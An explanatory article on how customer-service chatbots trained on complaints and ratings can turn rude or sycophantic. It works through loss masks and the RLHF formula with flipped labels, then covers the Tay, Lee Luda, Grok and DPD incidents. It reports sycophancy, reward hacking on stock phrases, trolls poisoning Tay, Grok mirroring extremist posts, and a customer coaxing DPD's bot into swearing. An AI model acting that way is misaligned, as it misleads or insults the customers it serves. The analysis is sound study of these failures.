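# Causes of unexpected outputs in customer-service chatbots trained on user feedback and complaints

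## How complaints and ratings become training data

A customer-service chatbot is a program that answers a company's customers by chat, email or phone. It tracks parcels, explains bills, issues refunds, and hands the conversation to a person when it cannot help. Current chatbots run on a large language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Some companies also train their chatbots on customers' messages and ratings. *Feedback data* means anything users supply that a company later uses in training, such as ratings, reactions, complaints, corrections and conversation logs. Some of it is angry, abusive or deliberately misleading.

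An *unexpected output* here means a reply whose tone or content the operator (the company running the bot) did not intend. Examples include insulting a customer, inventing a refund policy, and *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Researchers often measure rudeness with a *toxicity score*, an automatic classifier's estimate of how rude or abusive a text is.

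A chatbot can in principle learn rudeness from rude customers, but this depends on where in its development their words were used. Many problems can also occur in chatbots trained without any customer input.

### From a general model to a support bot

A chatbot starts as a general model trained on an enormous amount of text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the raw model Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated text about a deadline from an internet gambling law and a definition of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

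Part of that further training is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce example replies. An example is usually a whole conversation, but the model may learn to produce only part of it, called the *target text*, and just read the rest. A setting called the *loss mask* determines which words are target text. As Lambert explains, this training works fragment by fragment, making the model a little more likely at each position to write the specific words in the example. It does not separately check whether those words were polite.

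Ratings enter by another door. A *reward signal* is a number that tells the model during training how good a reply was. People cannot score every practice reply, so companies often build a *reward model*, which learns to predict how people would rate a reply and supplies the number in their place. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual name for the whole procedure. It judges complete replies, and it can push the model away from a bad one as well as toward a good one. (The formulas belong to the discussion of what the training methods predict.)

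Lambert regards this stage as largely a matter of style. In his example, which resembles a support request, someone writes in a panic about a presentation the next day. The model could tell them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it, or it could begin with sympathy and suggest a single run-through that evening. The advice is much the same in both replies, and raters' preferences determine which style the model adopts. Lambert also warns that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, so training can optimise it too far. In *reward hacking*, a model raises its reward through a superficial feature without giving a better reply.

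The operator then adds a *system prompt* and a search step, neither of which changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before each conversation. In the search step, software looks up company documents while the customer waits and pastes the relevant passages into the model's input.

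One example is Fin, a customer-service bot from the company formerly called Intercom. The company renamed itself after the bot in May 2026 (ITPro, *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn*), and Salesforce completed its purchase of the company on 10 September (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*). A product page, Fin's *AI engineered for precision, speed, and reliability*, describes how the bot answers a question. Software first cleans up the customer's question and checks it for safety and relevance. A retrieval model then searches help articles, resolved conversations and connected systems, and a reranking model picks the most useful results. The main model then writes an answer that follows the operator's policies, and a last check validates the answer before the customer sees it. Operators can also configure the tone.

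Any of those steps can produce a strange reply with no training involved. An old help article may contradict the current policy, or a tone instruction may be clumsily worded. Editing a prompt can also have less obvious effects. In *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026), Fergal Reid, the company's chief AI officer, argued against hand-writing a separate prompt for each client business, partly because changing one part of a prompt affects how the bot performs somewhere else.

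Many companies use only prompts and search. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners running 86 deployed or pilot systems and found that 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models instead of adjusting weights. This figure is only a rough guide to customer service, because the survey covered all sectors and external customers were the main users of just 40% of the systems. Pan and colleagues also caution against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence. Still, it seems safe to say that many deployed bots have never been trained on complaints. If one of those bots turns rude, training on its operator's complaints is not the cause. The supplier of the underlying model could in theory train on the chats, though contracts may forbid this, as Fin's contracts with its outside AI providers do.

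### Where one angry ticket can go

Suppose a customer of an online shop types, "Third time I've asked, you useless robot." The shop's software saves the message as a ticket, which is a record of one request. That ticket can end up in any of five places, often several at once.

A customer's message can become target text, which the model is trained to produce. If a team fine-tunes a model on complete transcripts without a loss mask, the model learns to write every line, including a customer's "you useless robot". This is the direct way for a bot to copy customers' words. Some companies deliberately train a separate model, called a user simulator, to play the customer so that the service bot can practise. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) built one at the payments firm Ant International, described in *How to Train a Real-World Silicon Concierge*. They fine-tuned it on a mix of filtered human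 dialogues and synthetic ones so that it would write in fragments and ask follow-up questions as real customers do. *Reinforcement fine-tuning for voice agents*, from the voice-bot company PolyAI, also describes a simulator, trained on logs with personal information removed. The simulator may learn to be irritable, as its role requires, while the service bot only has to read what it writes.

The loss mask usually excludes the customer's ticket, so the model is trained only to produce the reply that followed it in the log. It learns to meet anger with help if that reply was "I'm sorry about that, let me find your order", but it can just as easily learn a tired human agent's "As I have already explained". The reply therefore deserves more scrutiny than the insult. Tong and colleagues selected for good replies by building their set of 200,000 fine-tuning examples around exemplary dialogues from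 what they call premium service logs. Careless selection may do more damage than a few curt answers, because training on bad examples from one narrow area sometimes leads to broad bad behaviour, known as *emergent misalignment*.

The ticket can also become a rating, either because the customer presses a thumbs-down button or because software infers a rating from the message. Fin uses a small model called the Feedback Parser to label customers' responses as positive, negative or neither. An angry message then reaches training only as a negative rating of the bot's previous answer, regardless of its wording. If that answer was useless, the rating helps improve the bot.

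Copying customers' words and learning from their ratings need separate treatment because a bot that learns from ratings can go wrong without ever repeating a customer's phrase. How it goes wrong depends on who is rating. *Helpers* are users who give feedback in good faith, while *trolls* deliberately give bad feedback. Trolls produce *flipped labels*, ratings that say the opposite of the truth, such as an insult marked as acceptable. Helpers can also flip a label by pressing the wrong button. Even when helpers rate honestly, they may prefer answers that agree with them, which can make the bot sycophantic.

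A fourth possibility is that a complaint ends up in the knowledge base, the documents the bot searches during a chat. Fin's retrieval step searches resolved conversations as well as help articles, so if someone solved the customer's problem, the exchange could resurface months later when another customer asks the same thing. The old complaint would then be part of the model's input as it generates a new answer. This involves no training, and deleting the entry ends its influence. Fin's *Podcast EP1* (2025) also links to the company's research on turning support conversations into suggested help content. An article rewritten this way would presumably describe the customer's problem without repeating any insults.

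The company may instead just count the ticket in a report that isn't given to any model. Intercom's report template for Fin includes resolution and escalation rates and a customer experience score, and the customer's complaint would slightly lower some of these. The complaint can still change the bot if a manager reads the report and rewrites the system prompt in response.

### What Fin trains on

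Until early 2026, Fin answered customers using off-the-shelf models, first a version of OpenAI's GPT and later Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0, according to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, published on 26 March 2026. By then, nearly all of Fin's English-language chat and email ran on Apex 1.0, which Intercom had trained for customer service.

Intercom built Apex from an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has released the weights for others to use. It declined to tell VentureBeat which model, confirming only that it has hundreds of billions of parameters (another word for weights). Intercom then trained the model further on service data accumulated through Fin, using reinforcement learning that VentureBeat describes as grounded in real resolution outcomes. The aim was to teach the model tone and judgement, and to have it recognise when a customer is still frustrated. Fin's AI group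 lists both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several replies to the same message against one another. Because Intercom has not disclosed the base model, if Apex answers a customer oddly, outsiders cannot run the original model on the same message to check whether the habit was there before Intercom's training.

The performance figures come from the company itself and do not measure rudeness. Intercom reported a resolution rate (the share of cases closed without a human) of 73.1% for Apex 1.0, against 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Fin reports that Apex 2.0, the successor, had 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations, or made-up statements, than Apex 1.0. It attributes the gains to a stronger base model and new training data.

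*AI model training and fine-tuning*, an Intercom help article by Doyle, gives the fullest account of the training data. The company trains on logs of Fin's conversations with customers, details such as the date and answer length, and the articles Fin retrieved. It excludes conversations between clients' human agents and their customers. It also automatically excludes several groups of clients, including trial accounts and those with workspaces hosted in the EU or Australia. Any other client can opt out.

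Before training, Intercom removes anything that could identify a person or a client business. This protects privacy but doesn't filter out angry language. A message such as "Third time I've asked, you useless robot" contains no name or address, so it would pass through unchanged. Doyle mentions no step that screens for abuse, and he doesn't specify whether customers' messages are ever used as target text, which the model is trained to produce.

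Leaving out the human agents probably matters more for tone, since it keeps tired agents' sarcasm out of the training data. The replies in Fin's older logs came mostly from GPT and Claude models, which their makers had already trained to be courteous. Ant International instead used records of human service, relying on selection and on a reward model that scores conversations on 20 points, including empathy and robotic phrasing. Tong and colleagues report that the share of inquiries their bot resolved rose from 64.3% to 83.3% in an *A/B test*, which randomly gives users one of two versions and compares the results. That result reflects the whole redesign, so it doesn't show how the human logs affected the bot's tone.

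If resolved cases supply the reward, the training signal depends on how "resolved" is defined. For billing, Intercom counts a case as resolved when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for anything more. The company acknowledges that a frustrated customer who leaves this way is counted as an "assumed resolution". A customer who types "you useless robot" probably gets a human agent, because Intercom's chatbot, Fin, escalates by default when it detects frustration, and the case does not count as resolved. If an equally frustrated customer closes the window without complaining, the case does count. Using that silence as a training label would record a failure as a success, which is a flipped label even though no one was trolling.

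It is unclear which resolutions feed the training reward, because Intercom's definition concerns what clients pay for. Reid told Bronsdon that the main measure is the "hard" resolution, in which the customer explicitly confirms the answer, and that this measure keeps the team from building a bot that merely deflects people. He also expects the ratio of assumed to confirmed resolutions to stay roughly constant between models, so a model that raised its resolution rate by driving customers away should visibly change that ratio. He has also found that the resolution rate depends on more than the quality of the answer. Slower replies resolve more cases, and he guesses that the wait makes customers think the bot has worked harder.

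## What the training methods predict about tone

A complaint can change a model's weights either as text to copy or as a rating. The mathematics of both is simple enough to work through by hand, and it yields testable predictions about tone.

### Copying customers and agents

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For one conversation the loss is

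L = −Σ m_t log p(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_t is the fragment of text at position t, x_<t is everything before it, and p(x_t | x_<t) is the probability the model assigns to x_t given x_<t. The mask m_t is 1 for target text and 0 for text used only as context. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of openly available training data for assistants, uses this form, with 1 for the assistant's words and 0 for the rest.

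The loss for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a word at 0.9 adds about 0.1 and a word at 0.001 adds about 6.9. Training therefore adjusts the model most strongly toward the target words it had rated least likely, which for a polite model include insults. If training ran to completion, the model's probabilities would match the frequencies in the target text. If 5% of the target replies to angry customers were curt, the finished model would be curt with about 5% of such customers, however courteous it was at the start.

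Setting m = 1 on customers' turns trains the model to write what customers write, including insults. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Flipping the Dialogue*, training a raw model on the user's side of about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations. On a measure of varied wording, the model's opening messages scored 94.55%, compared with 94.01% for real users and 74.42% for GPT-4o instructed to play a user. They conclude that a raw model is neutral and can be trained towards either the user's or the assistant's role.

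Forgetting the mask doesn't necessarily make a bot rude, though. The text before each turn normally includes a marker showing who is about to speak, so a model trained on both sides learns to write insults after the customer's marker and help after the agent's. In live use, the software supplies the agent's marker. Rude output is more likely if an export has lost or swapped the speaker labels, or if the model continues past its own turn and writes the customer's next message. Some of the customers' tone could also carry over into the agent's replies, since the same weights produce both.

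There is little reason to risk training a support bot to imitate its users' messages. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a report on Meta's public chatbot, says that the human's messages are usable training targets when the two speakers play roughly similar roles, but that they can't be used directly when people treat the bot as an assistant, because people don't want the bot to treat them as one. In a support chat, people are clearly treating the bot as an assistant.

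A team could still train a chatbot to imitate customers by accident. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a setting that developers of this widely used training library can switch on to train only on assistant messages. According to a copy of the documentation hosted by Mintlify, the loss covers the full sequence when the data consists of plain conversations, but only the completion when each example is split into a prompt and a completion. So whether the model learns customers' words from the same tickets may depend on how the team formatted the file.

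When customers' turns are masked from the training loss (m = 0), the model still sees them as context, according to *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of chatbots with assigned personas. A chatbot trained on the logs of an agent who is warm with most customers and short with abusive ones therefore learns the same pattern. A high average level of courtesy across the logs would hide it.

The choice of mask also affects tone. Lambert describes two common options for long conversations: train on the final assistant reply only, or on every assistant reply. With the second, the model is trained on an impatient line halfway through a ticket even if the agent apologised at the end. The first option skips that line, unless the team also splits the conversation into several examples so that each reply comes last in one of them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes a finer control,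 a weight of 0 or 1 for individual assistant messages, which a developer could use to keep a curt reply as context without training on it. OpenAI has since closed the service to new users, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*, but anyone who controls the mask can do the same.

### Learning from ratings

Training on ratings starts from a different quantity. It looks for the reply probabilities π that maximise

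average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from π_ref, those of the model before this stage, so the second term is a penalty for change. Lambert derives the solution in full. Dividing by β and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the expression into the divergence between π and a reweighted version of π_ref, plus a term that π cannot affect. That divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two are identical. The best possible π is therefore the reweighted version itself:

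π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

In this formula, x is the customer's message with the conversation so far, and y is a complete reply. π_ref(y|x) is the probability of that reply before training on ratings, π*(y|x) is its probability afterwards, and r(x,y) is its reward. The constant β controls how close the model stays to the original, so a large β means little change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, probability concentrates on the replies with the highest reward among those the original model could already produce. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the products still need rescaling to add up to 100%.

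Suppose a bot answers a certain angry message politely 90% of the time, curtly 9.9% of the time and with open hostility 0.1% of the time. Raters give these replies +1, 0 and −1, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the polite share by exp(2), about 7.39, leaves the curt share unchanged, and multiplies the hostile share by exp(−2), about 0.135. After rescaling, the bot is polite 98.5% of the time and curt 1.5% of the time. Hostile replies fall about fiftyfold, to 0.002%.

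Now let a share q of the ratings be flipped labels. A reward of r arrives as r with probability 1 − q and as −r with probability q, so its average is (1 − q)r − qr, or (1 − 2q)r. Putting that into the same example gives these results:

| Share of ratings flipped (q) | Polite | Curt | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.002% |
| 0.2 | 96.8% | 3.2% | 0.01% |
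| 0.5 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 72.6% | 26.5% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 53.4% | 43.4% | 3.2% |

Ratings still make the bot more polite when a fifth of them are false. They have no net effect when half are false, and beyond that they make it less polite. When 80% are false (q = 0.8), hostile replies rise ninefold, but a manager reading transcripts would probably notice the curt replies first, because they make up more than a quarter of all replies.

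The formula applies to each message x separately, so what matters is the share of wrong labels for that kind of message. It would take a great many trolls to flip most of a company's ratings, but nearly all the labels for one group might be wrong even if only five per cent of all labels are. This could happen with frustrated customers who close the window and are recorded as satisfied.

Adding the same amount to every reward for a message changes nothing, because the rescaling removes it. Customers whose bad mood leads them to rate every possible reply one point lower therefore do not make the bot ruder. Trolls who praise insults also have little effect if everyone else keeps praising politeness. In the example, if hostile and polite replies both receive +1, the share of hostile replies ends at 0.11%, close to where it began.

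Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same threshold when unreliable tests grade computer programs. They subtract from 1 both the share of bad answers the tests accept and the share of good answers they reject. If both shares equal q, the result is 1 − 2q. A positive result means the model improves, zero means it drifts, and a negative result means it gets steadily worse. Their basic analysis has no β term, so errors below the threshold slow the learning but don't change where it ends. With β included, these errors also make the end point worse, as the table shows.

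Real training can fail below the threshold. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic graders. In one, a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped, where the formula predicts only slower progress. These results come from mathematics problems, not customers' opinions, but they are reason enough not to treat every q below one half as safe.

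A company that knew q could correct for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) derives an adjusted reward from known error rates. In this symmetrical case, the adjusted reward is the rating divided by 1 − 2q. But q is hard to determine, and when it is near one half, the division greatly magnifies random fluctuations.

If a company retrains every month, starting from last month's model, the multipliers compound. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that in theory k such rounds produce the same result as one round with β/k. If 80% of the ratings were flipped in every round, hostile replies in the invented example would reach 5.8% after two rounds, 23% after three and 53% after four, though the company would probably notice before then. The equivalence was only partial in the paper's experiments. The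 two procedures matched on the reward model's score, but repeated rounds gave better true quality than a single round with a lower β.

### What copying can add and ratings cannot

The main difference between the two kinds of training is that copying can add new language, while ratings amplify or suppress replies the model already produces. If a reply has zero probability, multiplying that probability by any reward still gives zero.

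Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, that light training makes a behaviour more common if the original model's replies that show it earn higher rewards on average than those that don't. They apply this result to agreeing with users' false beliefs, but it holds for curtness too. The size of the change also depends on how much the original model's replies vary. If it almost never gives a certain kind of reply, the ratings have little effect on how often it does.

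A language model gives nearly every string of words at least a tiny probability, so what matters in practice is whether a reply ever turns up during training. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning, which imitates replies that someone supplied, from reinforcement learning, which updates the model from its own generations. If the software samples eight replies to each message and 0.1% of replies are hostile, about one message in 125 produces a hostile reply to score. If only one reply in a million is hostile, a whole training run might never produce one.

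A model trained by imitation can learn wording it would not have produced on its own, because the target text supplies the words. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that had to learn an unfamiliar format for calling tools. The model would not have invented the format, so the team first taught it by imitation, which gave reinforcement learning well-formed output to grade. A model could pick up a sarcastic phrase peculiar to one call centre in the same way.

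Fine-tuning and training on ratings can also produce curt replies in sequence. Fine-tuning on careless logs might raise the share of curt replies from almost none to a few per cent, and training on bad ratings could then multiply them. An investigator who looked only at the ratings would miss that the curt replies came from the logs.

*Capsule Lens* (2026) summarises a dispute about this contrast. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model can already do, while others find that long training adds new abilities. However, the dispute is mostly about solving reasoning problems, and a chatbot hardly needs a new ability to be curt with a customer.

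### Honest ratings that teach the wrong lesson

Ratings can also mislead when every customer is sincere. Suppose a bot correctly and kindly refuses a refund, and the customer presses thumbs-down. The customer is judging the refund policy, but the training data records the rating as a −1 for the reply.

A single satisfaction score mixes several judgements. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) describes a customer who wrote politely about a refund that would not go through, thanked the agent and then rated the conversation 1 out of 5, calling it "too convoluted". *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge what drove satisfaction in 8,880 support sessions at a consumer-goods company. The model named resolution as the main driver in 25% of sessions, the agent's handling in 11% and product quality in 8%. In 4.8%, it judged that the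 customer was happy with the agent but unhappy with the product. These are the model's readings, not customers' own explanations, and both papers come from Dimension Labs, whose platform does this kind of labelling.

The effect on tone depends on how the company collects ratings. A log usually holds one reply and one rating per customer, so a reward model has to learn by comparing different customers' conversations. Refusals use distinctive phrases, such as "unfortunately" and "I understand how frustrating this is". The reward model would associate these phrases with the thumbs-downs that customers gave because of the refund policy, so the bot could become colder. It could also learn to promise refunds that the company does not give.

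The problem is largely avoided when raters compare two replies to the same message and both replies refuse the refund. Disappointment at the refusal counts equally against both, so the main remaining difference is the wording. Reward models are usually trained on such comparisons and, as Lambert explains, learn only from the difference between two scores.

A reward model can also learn to favour a surface feature that happens to accompany praise. *SteerRM* (2026) lists length, wordiness, politeness and formatting among the common examples. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds agreement with the user, which people tend to favour, and attributes the preference for length to the data, where longer replies appear unusually often among the ones people chose. Stock phrases can also serve as cues. In a set of mathematics answers, *UNMASK* (2026) found that replies containing "let me help you solve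 this step by step" had 22.7 times the odds of being the preferred answer.

Rewarding politeness can also reward other features of polite replies. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model trained on pairs in which the politer reply won. The politer replies were also 29% longer and had 37% more hedging words, and in 41% of pairs only the politer reply contained an exclamation mark. On a separate test set, the correlation between the model's preferences and extra hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26 after training. A company that rewarded courtesy in this way might get a chatbot that was courteous but less likely to give a straight answer.

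Systematic grading errors are more dangerous than the same number of random ones, because the model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic problems. When the grader wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate grader. With a similar error tied to the opening "Certainly", the share plateaued at 64.3%. A support bot trained with such errors would probably overuse whatever pleased raters, such as apology or agreement. The formula gives no reason to expect hostility unless hostile replies are rewarded more than polite ones.

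### Where the theory stops

The formula for ratings describes a finished optimisation, but *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the algorithms in common use only approximate the objective. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. Lambert reports that it can lower the probability of *both* replies in a pair, and some researchers think the freed probability goes to behaviour that nobody rated. If so, a tone could become more common even though nobody had rated it.

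The worked example also assumes that the reward model predicts the ratings correctly on average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty for change fails when the model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors, though occasional, are too common to ignore. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong training a few replies with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average and reverse the direction of change. Hostile replies could in principle become more common this way even if most of them scored badly.

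Neither formula predicts how a habit spreads between topics. The reward optimum is defined separately for each message x, so in the formula, training on billing disputes has no effect on answers about delivery. An actual model uses the same weights for both. Curtness learned from billing logs might stay confined to billing, carry over to delivery, or turn into emergent misalignment, and the formulas are compatible with all three outcomes.

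## Incident reports and what they reveal about causes

In theory, training on complaints and ratings can make a bot ruder, but it is harder to say whether this has ever happened in public. Five incidents are relevant, two involving customer-service bots and three involving bots built for general conversation. In each case, it matters where the offending words came from and whether the company had trained the bot on its users' material.

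### Tay and the trolls

Microsoft released Tay, an entertainment chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It posted more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours. Some were racist or praised Hitler, and Microsoft took Tay offline. Tay has become the standard example of a chatbot that trolls taught to post hateful messages.

Microsoft disclosed little about whether or how users taught Tay. Fortune (2016) reported that, at launch, the company promised Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that, after the shutdown, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users "to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Peter Lee of Microsoft Research described a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not say what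 it was.

Many of Tay's worst tweets came from a "repeat after me" command, which let anyone dictate a sentence for Tay to post under its own name. Repeating a sentence takes no learning, but some replies had nothing to do with the command. Daum News' *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster* describes an exchange in which someone asked Tay about the Holocaust and it answered "It was made up".

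Tay's software might have produced such a reply after adjusting the model's weights using that day's tweets, or it might have stored users' messages and picked one that seemed to fit. The reply might also have come from the public data that Microsoft used to build Tay. To distinguish these causes, someone would have to ask Tay the same neutral question from a fresh account early and late in the day. Microsoft's public explanations include no such comparison.

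Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020), in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, treat it as established that Tay was learning, and print a few of its tweets as examples. At 8:32 pm on 23 March, Tay calls humans "super cool". At 8:59 the next morning, it says it hates everybody. Rivas and colleagues write that the change took minutes, but their own timestamps are more than twelve hours apart. The order of the tweets is also weak evidence of learning, because trolls were arriving during those hours, and a bot that learned nothing would still have posted nastier tweets as the messages sent to it got nastier.

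Accounts of the cause have become more definite over time. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) introduced a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, which Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE released that October. According to the catalogue's *Case Studies Page*, Tay used its conversations as training data and the attackers poisoned that data. The only source the page lists is Lee's 2016 blog post. MITRE's later version, which the website PromptRiskDB reproduces, adds that the dictated insults skewed Tay's dataset and that Tay then repeated such language unprompted to innocent users. This unprompted repetition would be good evidence of learning if someone had published the exchanges.

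Tay probably retained something from its users, since Microsoft had a part in the catalogue and could have corrected a mistake about its own product. It is still unclear whether Tay's weights changed or it only added to a store of phrases. Either way, Tay was taking in public messages within hours, whereas a company that trains on old support logs between releases has time to inspect them first.

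### Lee Luda and the private chats

The origin of the words is much better documented for Lee Luda, a chatbot from the Seoul start-up ScatterLab. Luda had the persona of a 20-year-old female student and appeared on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. Daum News collected some of the replies that users shared. Luda answered "I really hate it" to a question about lesbianism, and "I'd rather die" when a user asked what it would do if it were disabled. When another user asked for its home address, it gave a real person's address.

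South Korea's privacy regulator opened an investigation in January 2021 and fined ScatterLab 103.3 million won (about $93,000) that April. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* (2021) summarises the regulator's findings that ScatterLab had collected users' messages from KakaoTalk, a messaging service, through two of its other apps. One of those apps, Science of Love, analysed couples' chats to estimate their affection. The company used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users to train Luda's model. It also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a response database and programmed Luda to answer by selecting one of them.

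The first version of Luda replied with sentences that real people had already written and sent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee Lu-da, Korea's chatbot trainwreck, is back with a new brain* (2022). Its training therefore governed which reply it selected, while the database supplied the wording. This is the clearest of the five cases of users' words reaching other users, but the reused sentences resemble old tickets in a support bot's knowledge base more than target text. ScatterLab could have stopped a particular sentence from appearing by deleting it from the database.

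Some of the sentences may have been harmless when people first sent them. "I really hate it" could have been about a film or a plate of food. It became an insult when the software used it to answer a question about lesbians. A filter that checks each sentence on its own would probably not remove it.

ScatterLab relied on such a filter. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, told Chea (2021) in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* that the company had run a six-month pilot with about 2,000 people and banned biased and violent keywords found in their conversations. He called this insufficient, since 820,000 people went on to talk to Luda. A longer list would not have helped much with the replies quoted above, because none contains a word that anyone could sensibly ban. Kim similarly said that "I don't like that person" may or may not be discriminatory, depending on the context.

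Trolls tried to corrupt Luda. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* describes guides on male-dominated forums that explained how to "train" it to respond to sexual commands. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) carried a subheading saying that users had taught the bot hate speech. But in the same article, Kim denied that Luda immediately learned from its conversations. If he was right, the trolls found prompts that led the software to select hostile responses they had not taught it.

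Kim planned to train Luda on the abuse within the first quarter of 2021, using the "hostile attacks" with signals to mark what was acceptable and what was not. ScatterLab suspended the service a few days after he announced this, so the incident does not show how that training would have turned out.

Some facts are still in dispute. The regulator found that ScatterLab had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used for training, but Kim told Chea that the company had removed all letters and numbers from its database. Kim also said that 19 of the roughly 20 controversial screenshots were manipulated or "mosaics". The regulator investigated privacy, so its decision does not settle whether the screenshots were genuine. Chea (2021) noted in *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages* that when officials began their work, there were no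 reports of anyone investigating the remarks themselves. ScatterLab says it has since erased the databases, so nobody can check the disputed replies against them.

The legal case went on for years. In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered ScatterLab to pay users up to 400,000 won each, and the company appealed, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

Luda returned in October 2022 with a model that composes its own sentences. ScatterLab also added automatic screening and a penalty system for abusive users. Its developers expected the new version to be friendlier but less predictable. A bot that composes its own sentences is less likely to send a stranger's message word for word, but its faults are harder to remove because developers can't delete a single entry to get rid of a behavior stored in the model's weights.

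ScatterLab's material consisted of private conversations, mostly between couples, with no reported use of ratings. The case doesn't show how angry complaints affect a support bot's weights. It is more relevant to bots that search old conversations. Those bots usually give the retrieved text to a model as context, though, while Luda sent it directly.

### Grok and the posts it was reading

A bot can also turn hostile because of text it reads while answering. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to people publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

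xAI apologised a few days later in a statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes at length. The company blamed an update to a "code path upstream" of the bot, which it described as independent of the underlying language model. For 16 hours, outdated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

One instruction in the code described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* describes an instruction that led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts. As a result, Grok's replies contained "unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user", a phrase quoted in ARY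 News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*.

Suppose someone posts an antisemitic joke and tags Grok. The software puts the post into the model's input, along with an instruction to match the tone of the conversation, so the most likely continuation is another antisemitic joke. The model's weights have not changed, and the effect disappears when engineers remove the instruction. According to xAI, this is roughly what happened, and it involved no learning from users.

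That account does not rule out the model's training as a contributing cause. xAI claimed that the *update* had nothing to do with the model, but how readily a model obeys a bad instruction still depends on what its developers trained it to do. Before xAI's statement, Czopek (2025) wrote in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's training, which drew partly on X posts, and its instructions had both probably contributed. Czopek also pointed out that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, so the outdated code may not have been the only influence on Grok's posts. Giving the same posts and instructions to several models would show how much of the hostility was particular to Grok.

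The Grok incident shows that a bot surrounded by hostile messages can produce hostile replies without learning from them, which is a reason for caution about attributing Tay's replies to learning. The same could happen on a small scale in customer service. An operator might tell its bot to match the customer's style so that its replies sound natural. Most customers would get a suitably casual or formal answer, but an angry one might get sarcasm. Anyone reading the logs could easily conclude that the bot had learned rudeness from past complaints. Replaying the conversation without the style instruction would be a quick way to check.

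### DPD and Olive

The incident at the parcel firm DPD is less relevant than it looks. It involved a real support bot and a frustrated customer, but the customer asked for the outputs that were reported. In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, could not get the bot to track down a parcel, so he asked it for a joke and then began to experiment. Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer* (2024) quotes several of the results. When he asked for criticism of the company and told the bot to be "over the top in your hatred", it called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. When he asked it to swear, it replied with an expletive and said it would be "as helpful as possible, even if it means swearing".

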